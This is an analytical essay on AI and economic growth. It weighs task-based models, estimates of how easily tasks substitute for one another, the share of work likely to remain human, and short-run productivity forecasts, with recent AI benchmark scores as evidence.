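Workers do not move between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's introductory example. In their main model, when machines take over a task, the labour force spreads over the remaining tasks, and the exponent is 1/(1−σ).

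The movement of displaced workers to the remaining tasks explains much of past productivity growth in their account. They estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year between 1950 and 2023. At σ = 0.3, concentrating labour on fewer tasks raised its productivity by 1.43 × 1.7%, or 2.4% a year. The whole measured rise in labour-augmenting productivity (the part of technical progress that acts like having more workers) was 2.3% a year. If displaced workers had stayed idle, the same automation would have contributed only 0.7% a year. The 1.7% comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and the model assumes that workers can move freely, so these figures can't prove that they did, but they give no support to the claim that reallocation is unimportant.

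By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 81% of tasks in US private business in 2023 and earned 42% of income. With s = 42%, the static formula implies that making machines infinitely good at everything they already do would raise output by just 26%. If machines also spread to more tasks until people kept only 3%, one of the endings Jones and Tonetti simulate, the workforce would cover 3% of tasks instead of 19%. That would multiply output by a further 14, to about 18 times the 2023 level. Their simulated growth is slow because reaching that point takes so long.

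### When displaced workers can move

A third of the economy's inputs would probably not stay idle permanently. In the σ = 0.3 example, inputs in the remaining tasks earn 78% more than before, which gives displaced workers a strong incentive to move into those tasks. How quickly they can move depends on the work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that may stay human for decades include helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. A redundant bookkeeper could perhaps start care work within months, but becoming an electrician takes years of training and usually a licence, so a bookkeeper of sixty may reasonably decide not to try.

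Past changes in trade give some idea of the delay. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak review how labour markets respond to tariffs and import competition (abstract in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). The effects differ across industries, regions and occupations and develop slowly, so they infer that workers face important obstacles to moving. Import competition left most of the economy hiring as usual, whereas AI could displace people from many occupations at once.

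But many people wouldn't have to change jobs. Barnett classed 34% of tasks as remote, but in only about 13% of occupations were all five of the most important tasks remote. So most remote work is in jobs that include other duties, and a nurse who no longer writes up notes can spend the time with patients. Demirer and Horton distinguish a short run, in which the boundaries between jobs are fixed, from a long run, in which firms redesign jobs around what AI can do. In their model, a small improvement in AI can be enough to make a firm reorganise its work, so productivity may rise in jumps.

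Which tasks are automated also matters. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but employment and wages moved in opposite directions in the two. If machines take over an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining tasks may require expertise that few displaced workers have. AI might also make the remaining tasks easier to learn. Althoff and Reichardt (2025) include this "simplification" as a separate channel in a model where workers build skills and change occupations over time.

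The 1.78-fold gain has a further problem, even if every displaced worker moves immediately. The formula spreads freed inputs evenly over all the remaining tasks, including those that machines do today, but office workers who become builders can't do the work of cranes. Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of GDP, that σ is 0.3, and that all the cognitive workers move into the other jobs while the stock of equipment stays the same. Output rises by 48% instead of 78%. If investors later double the equipment as well, output reaches 2.4 times its original level.

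Pay changes much more than output in this example. People already in the physical jobs earn 78% more if nobody joins them. If all the displaced workers join them before any new equipment arrives, their pay falls by 63%. Electricians and nurses would have strong reasons to defend their licensing rules, which alone might make reallocation slow. The growth economist Benjamin Jones uses bottlenecks and price changes to argue in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. In this example AI is infinitely better than workers, and they still lose until investment catches up.

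My reading of the literature would be a poor guide here, but based on the arithmetic, assuming no reallocation seems to fit the first few years, and assuming full reallocation seems to fit a period of decades.

 The simulations of gradual automation depend on how long those first few years last.

### Today's cost shares and very large changes

The static formula uses only today's share of spending and σ, but it allows for shares changing as automation proceeds. At σ = 0.3, automating a third of the economy adds 19%. The remaining two-thirds then account for all spending, so another third of the original economy now makes up half of it, and automating that third adds 35%. Adding up separate estimates for software, accounting and law, each based on today's share, would therefore understate the combined gain from automating all three.

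Holding σ constant is harder to justify. Economists estimate it from modest changes in prices and quantities, but the exercise applies the estimate to an infinite change. Cheap remote diagnosis might replace many clinic visits at first, but the remaining patients would be those who need someone to examine them, so further substitution would be harder. Over decades, though, hospitals might reorganise around cheap diagnosis in ways that make substitution easier. Golub, an economist who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, called the fixed complementarity between people and AI in *GATE* a significant limitation. AI that does routine tasks makes experienced staff more valuable, but a better version might supervise or replace them.

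Today's shares also don't cover products that don't exist yet. Jones and Tonetti keep a fixed list of tasks, so they treat a tractor as a new way of tilling the soil rather than a new task. When tasks are complements, each new task is another link that can hold production back, so adding tasks could easily reduce output. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods and report that many of its predictions were the same.

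### The lesson of cheaper computing

Jones's favourite evidence for weak links is the hundred-million-fold increase in transistors since the 1970s. Computers invert matrices very quickly, Jones writes, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The comparison can't establish that σ is below 1, because people wouldn't be a hundred million times more productive in a Cobb–Douglas economy, where σ equals 1, either. Computers' share of US income is only 3–4%. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, a hundred-million-fold increase in an input with that share would raise output by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. Spread over fifty years, the gain would be 1.1–1.5% a year, about as much as all measured productivity growth in US private business. That seems too much to credit to computers alone, but the mismatch is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

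The share of income paid to computers is better evidence. Jones and Tonetti show that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers and other inputs are complements, the share should fall as computing power grows. Computers also took on new tasks over those years, which would have raised their share, so the fall is even stronger evidence that they are complements.

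Their history also limits how far the comparison applies to AI. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had improved just as fast, at least 87% of subsequent productivity growth would have disappeared. Better machines raised growth mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. Infinite software resembles the hypothetical economy with no new automation, while AI that takes over one kind of work after another resembles what actually happened, possibly at a faster pace.

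Jones accepts much of this. In the essay, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth once the vast majority of weak links have gone. He adds that the harms may come sooner than the benefits, because damaging a single link can cause large losses. In the May talk, he also offered a gloomier interpretation of the steady 2%. Perhaps growth would have slowed without electricity and computers, and AI is the next invention needed to maintain it.

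### Replies to the weak-link argument

Bayesian Investor argues that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects robots capable of general work around the end of this decade. The remaining limits would be things like energy. But a scarce complement holds back output whether it is labour or electricity, especially when σ is low. The argument therefore works only if people can expand the supply of energy much faster than the supply of workers, which is plausible.

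*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026), written in March about the January draft, gives a more detailed reply. Coey considers the draft a very reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will change optimists' minds, because little in the model is specific to AI. Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks through a single common stock of knowledge, whereas in practice companies would aim research at the bottlenecks, where the spending is. The static formula supports this, since the remaining tasks end up with all of the spending.

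Coey also proposes adding digital workers, which investors could build in any number. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people perfectly within a task and accumulate through investment. Jones and Tonetti also note that a new method of doing a task is equivalent to a more productive machine or worker. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at tasks that existing machines do badly, which amounts to a larger s. Economists and optimists disagree about the size of s, and no production function can settle that disagreement.

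The most important omission from Coey's list may be that people and machines often do a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, computers don't make people better at the tasks they still perform. Yet once machines can do the automated tasks in effectively unlimited amounts, output rises in proportion to people's productivity in the others. Giving electricians a good diagnostic assistant could therefore raise GDP more than making software free. At σ = 0.3, AI that made people 19% more productive at the remaining two-thirds of the work would add as much again to output as automating the first third infinitely well.

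Coey doesn't estimate these effects and concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than modeling them. Some of the suggested extensions, such as AI that improves AI research, involve feedback over time, which a static calculation can't capture. In the static calculation with σ = 0.3, the gain stays below 50% unless AI takes over much more than a third of the economy, displaced workers find other work, or AI also improves the work that people keep.

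## How easily tasks substitute for one another: the estimates

Economists have been estimating σ for more than sixty years, but nearly always for capital and labour. The growth calculations need to know how well tasks replace one another, and their results are extremely sensitive to the answer. If people keep 10% of tasks, machines supply unlimited input on the others and displaced workers move freely, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives these gains:

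| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in output | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold | 49-million-fold |

For growth to average 30% a year, the smallest gain would have to arrive within about 12.5 years and the largest within 67 years. The gains vary far less when machine input is limited. If machines are a hundred times as productive, the gains range from 17-fold to 55-fold.

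### Four elasticities with one symbol

The capital–labour elasticity describes a whole economy or industry. Trammell and Korinek's survey uses this elasticity, the one with thousands of published estimates.

The task elasticity measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, as when a builder spends longer on the plans to save time on site. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula and Jones and Tonetti's both require it. Barnett's calculation uses a coarse version, with only two kinds of work, remote and in-person.

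In consumption, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily people buy one good instead of another, such as recorded music when concert tickets become expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu assume it is 0.7 in their reply about human-made goods.

A separate elasticity measures how easily a machine can replace a person on the same task. Jones and Tonetti's model and *GATE* both treat the two as perfect substitutes. In real jobs, the effect of machines varies. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), contrasts self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. A model with perfect substitution can represent the autopilot's effect only by splitting the pilot's job into separate tasks, such as holding a course and landing in a crosswind. The elasticity between tasks then depends partly on how finely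 the modeller divides the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates for capital and labour. They argue that only values below about one-third would prevent massive gains, and that such values imply "stronger complementarities between tasks than we currently believe exist between capital and labor". This comparison would be a good reason to doubt such low values if the two elasticities should be similar, but in Jones and Tonetti's model the task elasticity is normally lower.

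### Estimates for capital and labour

Estimating even the capital–labour elasticity is hard. Suppose wages rise by 20% relative to the cost of machinery, and firms end up with 20% more machinery per worker. The elasticity might be 1, or it might be 0.5 if better machines would have led firms to buy half of the extra equipment anyway. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) cites a 1978 proof that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using only data on output, inputs and their returns over time. They must also make an assumption about technical change, or find wages that moved for reasons unrelated to it.

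The range of 0.45 to 0.87 is Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke's long-run estimate for the whole US economy. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (2020), they combine 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and they reject the Cobb–Douglas value of 1 throughout. The studies in their data disagree mainly because they model technical change differently.

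Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected a larger set of 3,186 estimates from 121 studies covering many countries. The average is 0.9 when every study counts equally, close to the 1 that Cobb–Douglas assumes, but they attribute much of that figure to publication bias, which they say nobody had examined in this literature before. A negative elasticity makes little sense, so researchers who find one will sensibly try another specification, whereas an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets published.

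Imprecise estimates tend to be higher than precise ones, whereas without this kind of selection they would scatter evenly around them. In the simplest of their regressions, estimates with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.58, and those with a standard error of 0.5 average 0.93. Extending the regression line to a standard error of zero gives 0.49, and several more elaborate corrections also give about 0.5. Researchers also seem to favour statistically significant results, since 30 estimates lie just above the usual significance threshold and nine just below it.

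The further drop from 0.5 to 0.3 depends on judgements about method. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, which differ in too many other ways. They also prefer studies that use firms' response to the cost of capital, and find that studies which leave it out report elasticities at least 0.2 higher. These two preferences alone give an estimate of 0.3. A longer list of preferences also gives 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. Accepting country comparisons raises the estimate to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2022 with the same headline figures.

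The two surveys disagree about why estimates vary. Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change make little systematic difference, while Knoblach and colleagues consider them the main cause. They largely agree that the elasticity is below 1. Gechert's estimate of 0.5, which corrects for publication bias but doesn't favor any method, is near the bottom of Knoblach's range.

Oberfield and Raval used a different method, building up from individual factories in the US Census of Manufactures. They compared how much machinery factories use in places with high and low wages. High local wages might reflect better technology, so they also isolated wage differences with other causes, including climate, since pleasant weather attracts workers whatever the local factories are like. They estimated that the elasticity within a factory is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

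The figure for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, factories that rely on machinery gain a cost advantage and take customers from those that rely on labour. In the simplest version of their model,

aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ) × elasticity within factories + χ × elasticity of demand

χ measures how much factories differ in their use of capital, from 0 if all use the same mix of machines and people to 1 if some use only machines and the others only people. For example, a factory elasticity of 0.4, a demand elasticity of 3 and a χ of 0.07 give an overall elasticity of 0.58. In their data, shifts between factories account for roughly a third of all substitution. This method needs no assumption about the path of technology, so for US manufacturing it deserves more weight than an average of older studies. But manufacturing is a small part of the economy.

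Young (2025), as summarised by Jones and Tonetti, estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4 to 0.5, using US industry data and a production function with capital, labour and purchased materials. He also finds that technical change has made capital less productive, which is surprising because machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti find the same using other data, with technical change reducing capital's productivity by 1% a year in US private business since 1950. They explain this by automation, which leads firms to spread their capital over more tasks, so each task gets less of it.

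Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) make the best-known case for an elasticity above 1. They estimated 1.25, according to Oberfield and Raval, by comparing changes in the price of capital across countries. They were trying to explain the fall in labour's share of income. Cheaper machinery can explain that fall only if the elasticity exceeds 1, because otherwise capital's share would not rise as machinery got cheaper.

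Later work gives reasons to discount the estimate of 1.25. Gechert and colleagues find that country comparisons push estimates up, and cite research by Glover and Short that attributes this result to biases. Oberfield and Raval offer another explanation for labour's falling share. They calculate that changes in technology reduced that share in US manufacturing by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, and that the rising cost of labour relative to capital only partly offset this. Even an accurate estimate of 1.25 would not show that tasks are substitutes, because it would also reflect firms handing tasks over to machines.

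### From capital and labour to tasks

Jones and Tonetti use the capital–labour estimates as a ceiling. In their model, each task goes entirely to machines or entirely to people, whichever is cheaper. If wages rise but no task changes hands, firms can save labour only by doing relatively more of the machine tasks and less of the human ones, so the capital–labour elasticity equals the task elasticity. But higher wages also lead firms to automate some tasks, which raises machinery per worker further. When the tasks within each group are alike, the relation is

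capital–labour elasticity = σ + the percentage rise in the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks for each 1% rise in relative wages

The second term can be large even if few tasks shift from workers to machines. If a 1% rise in relative wages moved machines' share of tasks from 81%, its estimated level in 2023, to 81.05%, the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks would rise by about a third of a percent. A task elasticity of 0.3 would then appear in the data as roughly 0.63, well inside the range for US manufacturing.

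Jones and Tonetti support their baseline of σ = 0.3 with estimates from Gechert, from Oberfield and Raval, and from Young. Their baseline is moderately lower than the last two estimates, to account for automation. But if Gechert's 0.3 is right, their baseline should be lower by their own argument, because 0.3 would be the upper limit. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the gain for f = 10% from 27-fold to 18-fold.

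The ceiling depends on each task being done entirely by people or entirely by machines. Oberfield and Raval's formula, applied to tasks instead of factories, covers the other cases. If every task used people and machines in the same proportions, doing more of one task and less of another would leave machinery per worker unchanged, so data on capital and labour would contain no information about how well tasks replace each other. Jones and Tonetti's model is at the other extreme, where each task uses only people or only machines and χ is 1.

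Suppose that χ is 0.5, that people and machines work in fixed proportions within each task, and that the elasticity between tasks is 0.8. The capital–labour elasticity would then be 0.4, half the task elasticity, so it would not be a ceiling on it. For example, each lorry needs one driver, however willing customers are to send their goods by rail. A defender of the ceiling could divide the work more finely, treating steering and pulling the load as separate tasks. The ceiling would hold again because those tasks are strong complements, but it would apply to a much longer list of tasks that nobody has measured.

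Their second piece of evidence, computers' falling share of US income, supports a σ below 1 but does not show how far below. The share has fallen from 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. If computers had kept the same tasks while their effective input rose tenfold, it would have fallen to 1.6% at σ = 0.7 and to 0.02% at σ = 0.3. Computing power has grown far more than tenfold since 2000, so new uses for computers must have offset most of the predicted decline. A low σ with many new uses and a higher σ with fewer fit the data equally well.

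### Evidence on software and AI

Recent estimates for digital capital differ from those for machinery in general. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separated information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital in a panel of European countries. Digital and intellectual-property capital together were gross substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital was a gross complement. AI belongs with digital and intellectual-property capital, and an average over all capital would hide this difference.

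The European result seems to support higher values of σ, but it measures substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's relation, a task elasticity of 0.3 is consistent with a measured elasticity above 1 if cheaper computing shifts enough tasks from people to computers. The result could mean that businesses keep finding new uses for software, rather than that software makes up for a shortage of nurses. It is harder to reconcile with the falling share of US income that goes to computers, although the two studies cover different assets and countries.

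Direct estimates are also scarce for models with a separate stock of AI capital. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, notes that earlier models treated automation capital as a near-perfect substitute for labour, and uses a lower elasticity instead. In this model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity exceeds a threshold well above standard estimates. The case for the lower elasticity rests largely on studies of industrial robots and other automation, some of which found stable or rising demand for labour. These studies are reasonable evidence about factory robots, but capable AI might take over work that those robots can't, such as supervising a robot welder.

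### Longer periods and larger changes

Substitution gets easier with time. In Gechert and colleagues' survey, short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. Even a long-run estimate may miss how wages affect what engineers choose to invent. When Oberfield and Raval allow for shifts in the frontier of available technology, the elasticity rises above their baseline of 0.5 to 0.7 but stays below 1. This might seem to justify using a figure close to 1 in a forecast for 2060.

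However, much of this adjustment is automation, which the growth calculations already include by lowering f. Using the long-run capital–labour elasticity for σ would therefore count automation twice. If the true task elasticity is 0.3 and f = 10%, output rises 27-fold. Using an estimate of 0.6, inflated by firms' past decisions to automate, would give a 316-fold rise. But some long-run adjustment is substitution between tasks, as when builders switch to prefabricated houses and replace work on site with work in a factory. None of these studies separates the two kinds of adjustment.

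Computers do not appear to have made substitution much easier so far. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates based on more recent data are higher, but by only 0.004 a year, or 0.2 over half a century. At that pace the elasticity would take about 175 years to reach 1. Oberfield and Raval find that it fell slightly in US manufacturing between 1972 and 2007. Knoblach and Stoeckl, reviewing the research on what determines the elasticity, include institutions as well as technology among the causes. Rules on who may sign off a building or prescribe a drug could therefore keep it low even if software were good enough to do the work.

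Estimates based on small price changes can also miss a bottleneck that is not yet scarce. Suppose remote and in-person work replace each other easily, with a σ of 2, but both depend on a third kind of work, such as inspecting and approving what others have done. This third kind accounts for 5% of spending and combines with the rest at a σ of 0.3. A study of remote and in-person work would correctly find a σ of 2, which implies that a hundredfold increase in remote work raises output about 30-fold. If the amount of inspection stays fixed, output would actually rise only 3.6-fold, and even unlimited remote work would add almost nothing more. Barnett's two-way division of work could miss a bottleneck in this way, as could any model that groups tasks broadly.

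Full automation raises a different difficulty, because the capital–labour elasticity is not fixed. It depends on how much machines' advantage over people varies from task to task. Past machines were superb at some tasks and useless at others, so a change in wages shifted only a few tasks between people and machines. If AI could do most tasks at a similar cost relative to people, a small fall in its price could shift many tasks to AI at once. The capital–labour elasticity would then rise far above past estimates, even if the task elasticity had not changed.

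Once machines do every task, human labour no longer limits output, though tasks at which machines improve slowly still could. Past estimates of 0.3 to 0.9 describe economies in which machines could not do most human work, so they are poor evidence against explosive growth under full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu's two main arguments assume that AI can replace human labour in general and do not depend on these estimates. The estimates are relevant to partial automation, where people remain essential.

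### The best-supported values

The evidence favours an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.7. The upper part of Knoblach's range looks doubtful after the correction for publication bias, and values above 1 depend on country comparisons or on digital capital alone. For tasks, about 0.3 to 0.5 seems the best guess, because the capital–labour figures include some automation, which has to be subtracted. How much to subtract is a judgement, and 0.6 or 0.7 remains possible because of the problem of mixed tasks. Jones and Tonetti's baseline is at the low end of the plausible range, while the 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu allow as an upper limit has little support as a task elasticity.

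Considerable uncertainty remains. Gechert and colleagues' confidence interval for σ runs from about 0 to 0.6, which implies a gain of between tenfold and 316-fold if people keep 10% of tasks (f = 10%). Growth could average 30% a year at every value in that interval if the whole change took less than nine years, and at none of them if it took more than 22. Within the narrower range of 0.3 to 0.5, the gain runs from 27-fold to 100-fold, and the share of tasks that people keep matters at least as much as σ. At σ = 0.4, raising that share from 10% to 30% cuts the gain from 46-fold to about sevenfold.

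## What share of work could stay with people

Erdil and Besiroglu call 5–10% a realistic value for f, the share of tasks left to people, and 25% a pessimistic one. At σ = 0.4, with unlimited machine input and free movement of workers, output rises 147-fold if people keep 5% of tasks, 46-fold if they keep 10% and tenfold if they keep 25%. For growth to average 30% a year, automation would have to finish within 19 years if people keep 5% of tasks, and within nine years if they keep 25%.

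Erdil and Besiroglu did not derive these shares from data. The 5–10% is their judgement about customers' tastes, based on a few examples, and they call 25% pessimistic because it is a large part of the economy. Since they admit that they have no good information about f, these labels deserve little weight. Their f refers to today's tasks, so it can't be compared with Jones and Tonetti's shares, which include tasks automated decades ago.

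Customers' tastes are only one reason work might stay with people. Some tasks are physically difficult, the law reserves others for people, and on others AI may be too unreliable to trust. The models represent all these obstacles as a higher f. The obstacles overlap, so adding up a separate share for each would count some work twice. A midwife's work, for example, is physical, licensed and personal, so better robots alone would not remove it from f.

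### Physical work

Barnett classed 34% of tasks as remote, which leaves 66% that need someone on site. For f to fall to 10%, machines would have to take over all the remote work and about 85% of the on-site work. Most of the automation needed to reach Erdil and Besiroglu's realistic range therefore depends on robots.

They accept that general-purpose robotics could prove very hard, and rank this among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. But they reply that the difficulty would cause a delay, not a permanent limit, and that the longest plausible delay is about 30 to 40 years. They base this on how much more computing power AI might need to automate the hardest tasks than the easiest.

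That reply applies better to a robot's software than to its body. In the 2015 source they cite, a spot-welding robot cost around $100,000, and they list the price of a robot that could do most physical jobs as an open question. Mass production might make such robots much cheaper. But if they stayed expensive, f would stay high even if the robots worked perfectly, because firms would keep employing people.

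Robot control software is improving quickly. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its latest AI model, reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test in simulation, up from 27.6% for the previous version. These scores are good evidence about control software, but simulated robots cost nothing to build, never wear out and can't injure anyone, so the scores are almost no evidence of how soon machines will do physical work such as rewiring houses.

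### Legal limits

A law could require a human doctor to approve a treatment or a human lawyer to argue a case, however good the software was. Erdil and Besiroglu call this an artificial bottleneck and doubt that it would last, because the gains from removing it would be large. They expect limits on AI to work like nuclear arms control, which is imperfect because countries have strong reasons to cheat. They cite England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the rules.

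The English ban was meant to keep technology from foreigners, which is harder than enforcing licensing rules at home. Competition between countries is a better reason to doubt that such rules would keep world growth low. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output let machines take over 90% of tasks, while output elsewhere stays the same. If output in those countries rises 46-fold, as in the calculation above, world output rises about twelvefold. To keep world growth low, most large economies would have to maintain strict rules for decades. The likelihood of that should be considered with the other probabilities.

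### Unreliable AI

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that unreliable AI could leave people with 25% of tasks. For example, suppose AI can do 90% of tasks, but someone has to check the results, which takes a fifth of the time the tasks used to take. People then do the original 10% plus a fifth of 90%, or 28% of the original work. If the checking is essential, the gain at σ = 0.4 falls from 46-fold to about eightfold. If checking takes only a twentieth of the time, people keep 14.5% of the work and the gain is 25-fold.

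Reliability could therefore matter more than whether AI can do a task at all. A company that expects costly mistakes has its own reasons to keep a person in charge, so this obstacle, unlike legal limits, needs no agreement between governments. But it should shrink as AI improves, since better systems make fewer errors and can do some of the checking themselves. Work that people keep because they fear what an AI might do on its own could last longer, since a more capable system may be more worrying to leave unsupervised.

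### Human service

A preference for human service might be permanent. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people may remain in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and as final judges of the values AI systems should follow. They do not estimate what share of the economy this work would make up.

Counting whole jobs would overstate f, the share of work that stays with people, because customers may want a person for only some of the tasks in a job. Parents may insist on a human teacher in the classroom without caring who marks the homework or plans the timetable. If a quarter of workers had jobs in which customers wanted a person, but spent only 40% of their time with them, f would be 10%.

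Human work can also survive without limiting growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their uses. Horses do not limit transport, because a lorry does the same job. Human services limit growth only if nothing else can make up for them. For example, parents may want a person to look after their toddler, and no number of cheap films would replace that. Neither the share nor σ has been measured for such services, so 5–10% is a reasonable guess, but so is 2% or 15%.

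### Estimates for the next ten years

Economists who forecast the next decade use much larger values of f. The best-known calculation is in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which appeared in a 2025 issue of the journal *Economic Policy*. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain from small improvements equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

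Acemoglu starts with an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks AI could help with or do. Weighted by wages, these make up 20% of US labour tasks. He then applies a finding from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, that using AI would be cost-effective for only 23% of the tasks it could do. This reduces the affected share to 4.6%.

Acemoglu estimates that AI saves 27% of the labour costs of each task, the average from two experiments in which people worked with AI assistants. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on total costs is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. If at most 73% of the exposed tasks are that easy, and the rest bring a quarter of the saving, the gain falls to 0.53%.

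Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get a result ten times as large. They keep Acemoglu's labour share, which they give as 57%, and change the other three inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of that worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
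| Labour's share of costs | 53% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Aghion and Bunel's higher exposure figure accounts for a factor of three. They take their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of at individual tasks. This is the weakest of their changes, because AI can share an ability with a worker without being able to take over the task. They have a better case on profitability, because the 23% figure reflects costs at the time of the study. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they did in the years before, AI will be profitable to use for about half of the exposed tasks within a decade. Their higher saving comes from adding an experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu left out of the main estimate because he considered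 it too narrow.

Other forecasts mostly fall between these two. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD working paper, puts the gain at 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job in which AI could do 45% of the work therefore doesn't count as exposed, so the choice of cut-off can change the result considerably.

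### Why the two kinds of estimate differ so much

Acemoglu forecasts what firms will do with AI over ten years. In his calculation, AI affects less than 5% of work and makes that work about a seventh cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu work out what would follow if AI could replace people almost everywhere, with machines taking over at least 75% of tasks and doing them in unlimited amounts. Both could be right about the same economy at different dates.

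The formulas also suit different sizes of change. For a change as small as Acemoglu's, σ hardly matters. If the freed inputs move to other work, the CES function gives a gain of 0.68% at σ = 0.3 and 0.72% at σ = 1, close to the 0.66% from Hulten's theorem. But if 90% of tasks became free, multiplying share by saving would give a 90% rise in output, while the CES function would give a 46-fold rise at σ = 0.4. The simple formula omits the output that freed workers add elsewhere once most tasks are automated.

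Even Aghion and Bunel's inputs would not produce sustained explosive growth. Their 60% and 50% together imply that AI affects 30% of work. If AI eventually did all of that work in unlimited amounts and every displaced worker moved to the remaining work, output would rise by about 80% at σ = 0.4. With that gain, growth could average 30% a year for only a little over two years.

The effects that the short-run estimates leave out may matter more than the estimates' inputs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. Acemoglu leaves out AI's effects on science because he considered large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave out the automation of research, but say that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. The omission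 is awkward because Eloundou and colleagues, whose data Acemoglu uses, found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed of 11 groups of jobs.

### What AI can do now

The forecasts above rely on experiments with early AI assistants. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, instead tests whether AI can finish a whole job. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

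In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that succeeds on 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version of Fable and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is very fast progress, but it does not mean that AI could do 41% of the economy's work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Freelance projects also come with a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to find out what the problem is and who needs to agree to the solution.

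If the projects did represent all remote work, AI could do 41% of Barnett's 34%, or 14% of all tasks, which would leave f at 86%. A perfect score would leave it at 66%. Even 14% is three times the share that Acemoglu expected AI to affect within ten years, and a finished project saves nearly all of the labour, compared with the 27% he assumed. If we put 14% and a full saving into the same formula, with labour at 57% of costs, the productivity gain is 8%, twelve times Acemoglu's figure. Firms would get that gain only if they could cheaply identify the successful projects, because more than half still fail.

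The score can also understate how many individual tasks AI can do. If a project has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 91.5% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 41% of projects without a mistake. A professional might then finish most of the remaining projects quickly by fixing the faulty step. A project-level success rate cannot distinguish this case from one where AI is excellent at some kinds of project and useless at others.

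Measures of exposure have the opposite weakness. They cover the whole economy, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that they show whether automation is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether it happens. Definitions also vary widely. One measure in their review puts 5.5% of jobs in rich countries at high exposure, compared with the 60% that Aghion and Bunel use.

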